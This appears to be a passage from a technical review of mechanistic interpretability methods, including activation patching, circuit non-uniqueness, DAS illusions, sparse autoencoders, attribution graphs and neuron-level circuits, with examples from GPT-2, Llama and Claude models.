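Researchers ran every possible part of a network with everything else removed and found 85 parts that computed XOR perfectly. For each part, they listed the logical operations that each neuron could be performing, given its activations. Each part had an average of 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activations, or about 45,500 across all the parts.

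They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry out its steps. A match counted as perfect if swapping the neurons' activations between inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each. So the standard tests could not determine which algorithm the network uses or which neurons carry it out.

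The numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because parts that differ by a single connection count separately. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so a test has few inputs on which to tell a right explanation from a wrong one.

It is hard to predict from these networks how many explanations would fit a language model, which is far larger but also performs far more tasks. Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000. But training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations.

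### Does the same problem occur in language models?

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar problem in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit for the Mary-and-John task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. Both circuits always ranked the right name above the other. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96. Across 20 such searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit.

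Chen, Jin and colleagues' own results give reasons to doubt their conclusion that the model contains many alternative mechanisms for the task, with no indispensable core. If the first two circuits were independent alternatives, removing the first should have left the second able to do the task. But accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits also achieved over 90% accuracy by themselves, so they look very much like a core.

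They then reduced those 11 connections to three, with which the model still chose the right name 86.7% of the time. The three connections run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. They probably don't show how GPT-2 does the task, because head 7 is one of the two heads in Wang and colleagues' study that lower the score of the name they attend to. In the full model, head 7 attends mostly to "Mary", so it lowers the score of the right answer.

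In the three-connection circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it presumably attends to every position equally. It would then lower the score of "John" twice, because "John" occurs twice, and the score of "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If this is right, the circuit passes the test by favouring the name that occurs less often, using a head that has the opposite effect in the intact model.

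A stricter test allows fewer such shortcuts. Chen, Jin and colleagues repeated another search method with different random seeds. The two least similar circuits shared 6% of their connections when circuits only had to produce the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for all tokens.

Circuits with different connections can also carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares 75 circuits, found in five Pythia models, that copy a token from earlier in the prompt. The searches used groups of tokens with different frequencies. Connections found with one group also worked for the others, even though the circuits looked specialised for rare or common tokens. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests can detect a difference in mechanism, as they did in small models trained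 to use two separate ones.

Whether uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for prediction or control without being the only valid one. But a developer who wants to remove a behaviour also needs to know whether another part of the model could still produce it. *Slaying the Hydra* therefore adds a measure called "kill", which compares the effect of removing the circuit with the effect of removing every component considered.

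### How a patch can create its own effect

Patching a whole head or MLP layer replaces all the information in its activations. To isolate one signal, researchers often patch only one direction in those activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains this direction so that patching it changes the model's answer in the intended way.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. They call this an interpretability illusion. Imagine a component with two activations. The first differs between prompts A and B, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second affects the answer, but is zero on both prompts. Now patch from A into B along the diagonal direction v:

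```
A = (1, 0)     B = (−1, 0)     v = (1, 1) / √2

patched B = B + (A·v − B·v) · v
          = (−1, 0) + (1, 1)
          = (0, 1)
```

The second activation is now 1, which changes the answer, but without patching it is not 1 on either prompt. Patching the whole component would have given (1, 0) and left the answer unchanged. The diagonal direction combines the first activation, which differs between the prompts but does not affect the answer, with the second, which affects the answer but is normally the same on both prompts.

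Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained directions to carry the order of the two names in the Mary-and-John task, one in an MLP layer that contributes little to the task and one in the residual stream:

| What they patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
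| The same, without the part that cannot affect the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100% means that the model scores the wrong name higher than the right one on average. Removing the part of the direction that should not matter eliminates most of the effect in the MLP layer but leaves nearly all of it in the residual stream, so DAS can also find a signal that the model uses.

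### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test in the third and sixth rows also rejects good explanations. They use a toy network from the original paper, which copies a number x:

```
hidden activations = (x, 0, x)
output             = 2 · (second activation) + (third activation)
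```

Both sides agree that the third activation carries the signal. Patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But the direction along this activation also has a part that cannot affect the output, because a rise of 2 in the third activation cancels a fall of 1 in the second. Without that part, the patch changes the output only to 1.8. By this test, the correct direction would therefore count as an illusion.

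Wu and colleagues also consider the MLP result too weak to need explaining, since the patch switched only 4.2% of answers. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may represent nothing more general than "give the other answer".

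The reply's objections to the test and about single pairs of facts are correct. Its claim that the effect is weak is less convincing, because several components usually share a signal in this task, and a shift of 46.7% from one of them is large. The reply also does not address the best evidence for the illusion. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones, they could still find a direction in it with an even stronger effect, and that effect cannot depend on anything the layer learned.

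In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a simpler check, comparing the effect of patching the learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the two-activation example, patching the diagonal changes the second activation by +1, patching the opposite diagonal changes it by −1, and patching the whole state changes it by 0.

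This happens often when training keeps rewarding a larger effect. On one published benchmark, the median score of DAS was two to three times that of patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained DAS to match the network's own effect instead of maximising it. This removed most of the excess just before the output, across fourteen models. By their standard, even the good direction in the table is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream.

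### When the map does the work

DAS can only choose directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) instead allows any function to translate between a network's activations and an algorithm's steps. It proves that, under mild conditions, every algorithm then matches every network perfectly. In its experiments, learned functions scored nearly perfectly even on networks with random weights, including on the Mary-and-John task.

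This result is possible because a random network can still preserve information about its input. A flexible enough function can use that information to do the computation itself, then translate its output back into activations that make the network produce the required answer. The function also worked on new test data, so testing on held-out prompts would not expose the problem.

One reply is to allow only linear functions, such as directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a pretrained language model that represents such a step non-linearly. This gives the restriction some support, although researchers have mostly searched with linear methods. The proof does not affect patches of whole heads or MLP layers, because patching them involves no learned function.

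### Does finding a component help to change it?

Even a correct explanation may not show where to intervene. The best-known evidence concerns how models recall facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, adds noise to the words "Eiffel Tower", then restores one part of the model at a time to see which brings back "Paris". Researchers used the results to choose which MLP layer to edit to make the model say "Rome" instead.

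Hase and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing does not indicate which layer is best to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that later work confirmed this in more models. Tracing can also be unstable. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the sentence was worded.

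The illusion may partly explain why edits work in the wrong layers. Makelov and colleagues showed that a common editing method is roughly equivalent to changing one direction in an MLP layer. When they removed the part of that direction that could not affect the layer's output, the edits almost entirely stopped working. An edit can therefore insert "Rome" through a new pathway, whether or not the layer stored "Paris".

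Hase and colleagues think tracing answers a different question from editing, and note that it correctly suggested which token to target. The relationship between tracing and editing success also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The correlation across layers was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other, where edits worked in many more layers than tracing identified. Two other localisation methods agreed with tracing in both models, so poor localisation is unlikely to explain the weaker correlation. In audio-language models, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better in places with stronger tracing effects.

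The gap also appears in mathematics. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines how five models choose between a plus and a minus sign. All five do so in late layers, along a single direction. But the same intervention at those layers controlled the sign in 4% of cases in one model and 93% in another, partly because other layers could restore the original choice.

### Removing knowledge so that it stays removed

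Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reply that localisation does help if it identifies the right mechanism. To make a model unlearn a fact, they use probes or path patching to find the components that look it up, then fine-tune only those. They report that rewording the question or retraining the model is then less likely to recover the fact than when they choose components by their effect on the output.

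This is compatible with the editing results. An edit at any of many layers can make the model say "Rome" once, so immediate success is weak evidence of where "Paris" is stored. Checking whether the old answer comes back is a better test, but it is still indirect, because nobody knows which weights of an ordinary model hold a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem with a testbed in which researchers decide where knowledge will be stored before the model learns it, so they can check whether an unlearning method targets the right weights.

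Success also depends on more than location. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) applied the same three unlearning algorithms, with the same data, to different models. With all three, unlearning did less damage to other knowledge in models that represented it more separately from the knowledge being removed.

The most practical way to predict what an intervention will do may be to try a weak version first. In *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026), knowing where a model represents a fact hardly helped predict whether an intervention would change that fact without affecting related ones. The model's response to a weak intervention was a much better predictor of the effects of stronger ones.

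### What a study needs to report

A study claiming that, say, twelve heads produce refusals in a chat model should state what the researchers ablated, at which token positions, what they replaced it with and how they scored refusal. The main result should hold with at least two kinds of replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for example, first uses zeros, then repeats its main experiments with averages. A study should also show how scores vary between prompts, without capping scores above 100%.

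The researchers should repeat the search with new prompts and random seeds, and report which heads recur. If the lists differ, they can test each set on the prompts that produced the others. They should compare the twelve heads with random sets of heads, and the search with the same search on randomised weights. They should also remove the twelve heads from the intact model. Finally, they should check that each head attends to the same tokens and has the same effect in the isolated circuit as in the intact model. This last check would probably have exposed the three-connection circuit.

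If the claim involves a learned direction, the study should report the effect of patching the whole component at the same place, results on held-out prompts, and any limits on the trained function. Repeating the training on a model with random weights would show how much of the effect the method can produce by itself.

A claim that developers should edit these heads needs a separate experiment. The researchers need to make the same edit to other heads for comparison, because tuning random heads also reduced sycophancy substantially. They should also test the edited model on reworded requests and ordinary tasks, and again after a short period of further training, because an edit can change the answer in the first test and still leave the original mechanism in place.

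## Would smaller units explain more than whole heads and layers?

Twelve heads could pass all of these checks and still explain refusal poorly if each of them also does unrelated work. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers, far fewer than the things it can do, which means many of them must contribute to several behaviours. Each MLP layer contains 14,336 neurons, and a researcher who knows that a layer matters still doesn't know which of its neurons do. Some researchers therefore study neurons, features that a second network learns, or pieces of the weight matrices.

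### One head with several jobs, one job across several heads

In 2023, Gould and colleagues studied a successor head in a Pythia base model. Successor heads promote the next item in a sequence, but on ordinary text this one also helped the model complete acronyms and copy earlier words, so its name describes only part of what it does.

Other heads seem to have several jobs because researchers describe them too narrowly. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two fitted together, and others did so if they clashed, as with a red banana. The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. They seem to check whether two things fit, though a researcher who tested them only on colours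 or only on sums might call them colour heads or arithmetic heads. Scaling up the output of just one of these heads reversed the model's answer.

A single job can also involve many heads. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". To prevent this, Kamath and colleagues had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, removing the information that Sally is an aunt from what those heads use to decide where to attend. They needed fewer than half as many when they also froze the attention of all the other heads, so self-repair probably explains part of the original number.

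### Features learned by a second network

Neurons are the obvious smaller unit, but many of them respond to inputs that seem unrelated, and Anthropic (2023) argued that they are not a natural unit for people to understand. A common explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers responded by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite a model's vectors as a longer list of features:

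```
features = max(0, x·W_enc + b)        mostly zeros
x        ≈ features·W_dec + c
```

The list is typically several times as long as x, but training penalises active features, so only a few are above zero at any position. Researchers label each feature by reading the text that activates it.

A transcoder has the same structure but takes an MLP layer's input and predicts its output, so it can replace the layer. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained a version in which each feature can also add to the outputs of all later MLP layers. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the output. The strength of a connection is the first feature's activation times a weight. For example, if a "Texas" feature has activation 2 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 1.5, it adds 3 to that feature's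 input. These contributions add up exactly because the researchers hold attention patterns and rescaling fixed.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Haiku with 30 million features. In its best-known example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph has a route from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which promote "Austin" together with features for capitals. It also has a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

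The method also adds to the account of refusal by showing which concepts the model combines to represent a harmful request. Patching a whole head does not show this. Lindsey and colleagues found general "harmful request" features, active mainly in chats, that receive input from features for particular kinds of harm. They conclude that fine-tuning assembled the general features from concepts learned in pretraining, which fits the finding that base models already separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

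### What attribution graphs leave out

The features reproduce the model only approximately. In an 18-layer test model, replacing all the MLP layers with features left the most likely next token unchanged on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original model was very confident. To match the model on a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms for whatever the features miss. In one case that matters for safety, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

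Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues chose twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. They often group similar features by hand, which is laborious and makes it harder to compare prompts. Even features that accurately reproduce the MLP outputs may use a different mechanism from the model's. For example, a cross-layer feature can add to many later layers directly, so it might do in one step what the model does in two.

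When researchers label a feature, they assume that more of the feature means more of the same concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that makes a model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. The experiment shows that a label tested at one strength may fail at another, but it does not show that ordinary features behave this way, because Hewitt trained the vector to do so.

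The largest gap is in explaining attention. On the Aunt Sally prompt, the original graph shows only that the model copied "Sally" from earlier in the text, not why it attended to that word, which is most of what a reader would want to know. Explanations of sycophancy would have a similar gap, since persuasion seems to change which answer letter a head attends to.

Kamath and colleagues extend the graphs by splitting the attention score into pairs of features:

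```
score(i,j) = Σ Σ (f·W_Q) · (g·W_K) / √d
```

Here f runs over the features at the current position and g over those at the earlier one, with extra terms for biases and errors. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, some heads attended to option B because a "correct answer" feature was active there. Moving that feature to another option changed the model's answer. But error terms hid much of how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

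With 100 active features at each position, a single attention score has 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features. The method also explains scores one position at a time, whereas softmax makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores of the other positions too. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) instead trains separate transcoders for the queries and keys of GPT-2, with about 10–20 active features per token.

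Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's team has since moved away from the aim of decomposing models completely. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

### Circuits made of neurons

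Learned features may be worth using despite their errors if they can explain a behaviour with fewer units than neurons can. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on the Llama 3.1 8B base model, which had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top ones, replaced the rest with averages and measured faithfulness on 40 new pairs. They also removed the chosen units from the full model to check whether the behaviour disappeared.

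Circuits of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and circuits of SAE features were no smaller for the same faithfulness. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they compared SAE features with the entries of the MLP layer's output instead of with its neurons. Each neuron's output vector can affect all 4,096 entries, so the effect of a few neurons looks spread across many entries. Using neurons instead of entries made circuits about 100 times smaller. Ranking the neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients removed the remaining difference in size between neuron and SAE circuits.

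If anything, the comparison favoured the SAEs, because a circuit could include an SAE's error term as a unit, and that term contains everything the SAE failed to capture.

Two hundred neurons are only part of a circuit. The test left the attention heads running, so it does not show how the information that "parents" is plural reaches the verb. Connections also far outnumber neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

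They then repeated the Dallas example in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups like those in Haiku. Picking neurons by their descriptions makes some resemblance to Haiku's groups likely, so the interventions are better evidence. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group produced the capitals of other states. The exception was the group for the general idea of a state.

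Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 was enough to make the model's top answer the state instead of its capital for most of 50 questions similar to this prompt. Analysing the MLP layer as a whole would not have separated this neuron's effect from those of the other 14,335.

### Are neurons easier to understand than researchers thought?

A small circuit is of little use if nobody can tell what its neurons do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, because the two can have different roles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these units had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

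These percentages depend on what counts as one function. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only its strong activations gives a single topic, but including the weak ones may give several. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the 90% as a rough guide.

Predicting a neuron's behaviour is a stricter test than judging whether its examples look related. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Using these descriptions, a judge model was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages that activate a neuron, though random text makes this fairly easy. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired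 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one neuron is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron promotes "John" in both cases. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

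A behaviour can depend on many neurons even when each one is easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although the neurons generally represented related concepts. Someone tracing a refusal might likewise understand each neuron but still have hundreds to consider.

### Splitting the weights

Neurons provide no smaller unit for attention. One option is to split a head's value-output matrix with singular value decomposition:

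```
W_V · W_O = Σ s(k) · r(k) · w(k)ᵀ        at most 128 terms in Llama 3.1 8B
```

Each term has its own input direction r(k), strength s(k) and output direction w(k), so a head could do two jobs using different terms. In 2025, Ahmad and colleagues split GPT-2's name movers this way and found several overlapping sub-functions along different directions.

All the terms share the head's attention weights, so this split cannot explain where the head attends. Researchers can study that separately through the query and key matrices. Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the product of these matrices tend to be positive in heads that detect a fit and negative in heads that detect a clash, which supports the roles they had assigned using features. In Llama and many other models, however, the effective product also changes with the distance between two tokens.

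Another drawback of singular directions is that they are always perpendicular, so if a head reads overlapping directions for two jobs, the decomposition will mix the jobs. It also treats each head separately, so it cannot identify a job that several heads share.

Parameter decomposition relaxes both restrictions by training the pieces:

```
W = Σ u(c) · v(c)ᵀ + Δ
```

Each piece again reads one direction and writes another, but the directions need not be perpendicular, and a piece can span several heads. Δ is the remainder, so the pieces plus Δ always equal the original matrix. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also train a network to predict which pieces each input needs. They then search among the pieces predicted to be unneeded for the combination whose removal does the most damage, and train the decomposition to withstand that removal.

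Testing combinations matters because the effects of different pieces can cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a standard faithfulness test, which ablates everything outside a circuit at once, could wrongly count both as unneeded. Removing either one alone exposes the mistake.

Braun and colleagues report that their pieces reproduce the model's output with fewer active units than transcoders need, and split concepts less. They also found attention pieces that span several heads and have understandable roles. Their findings give some support for neurons as units of explanation too. Linsefors (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that the decomposition uses fewer MLP pieces than there are neurons. If each neuron mixed many independent concepts, we would expect more pieces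 than neurons.

The model in these experiments has four layers and 67 million weights, about 1/120 as many as Llama 3.1 8B, and was not instruction-tuned. It is therefore unknown whether the method can separate the parts of a refusal in a chat model.

### How many units does an explanation need?

The published counts measure different things:

| Units | Model and behaviour | Units kept | Behaviour preserved | What the test leaves in place |
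|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | GPT-2 small, Mary-and-John | 26 of 144 | 87% | MLP layers |
| Neurons (Arora and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, verb agreement | About 200 | Nearly all | Attention heads |
| Learned features (Ameisen and colleagues) | Single prompts | Often hundreds, a tenth of the full graph | About 80% of what the full graph explains | Attention patterns, many error terms |

Only the verb agreement comparison between neurons and SAE features uses the same model, task and test for both, and there neurons do as well as features. In the neuron count, the same neuron at two token positions also counts as two units, whereas a head in the first row counts once for the whole sentence.

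The number of units needed rises sharply if they have to preserve everything the model predicts. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the specialised MLP blocks that each token uses, which raised the prediction loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

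These figures are compatible with a circuit of 200 neurons because that circuit only has to preserve the preference for "are" over "is", and the average activations of the other neurons supply much of the rest. The count for a long, varied behaviour such as a refusal probably lies between these extremes, but it would depend on whether the researcher scores the first word or the whole reply.

### Reasons to keep heads and layers

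Heads and MLP layers are parts of the model itself, so researchers can study them without training anything extra, and their outputs add up to the residual stream without an error term. They also have exact counterparts in the base model, which made it possible to transplant refusal and instruction following between models. A transcoder trained on the base model may fit the tuned model less well, and training a separate transcoder on each model gives two lists of features that researchers must match up.

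Neurons have the same advantages. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons in fine-tuned models with their counterparts in the base models and used the differences to help an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Avoiding extra training can therefore reduce accuracy.

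Whole heads and MLP layers are few enough to test directly. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,056 of them but more than 450,000 neurons, so researchers usually rely on gradient estimates for neurons. For an MLP layer, it makes sense to patch the whole layer first and then look for the neurons responsible. For attention, heads are still the most practical starting point, because the smaller units either require training another network or have had little testing in chat models. After patching identifies a head, splitting its attention scores or its output matrix can help determine which of its functions matters for the behaviour.
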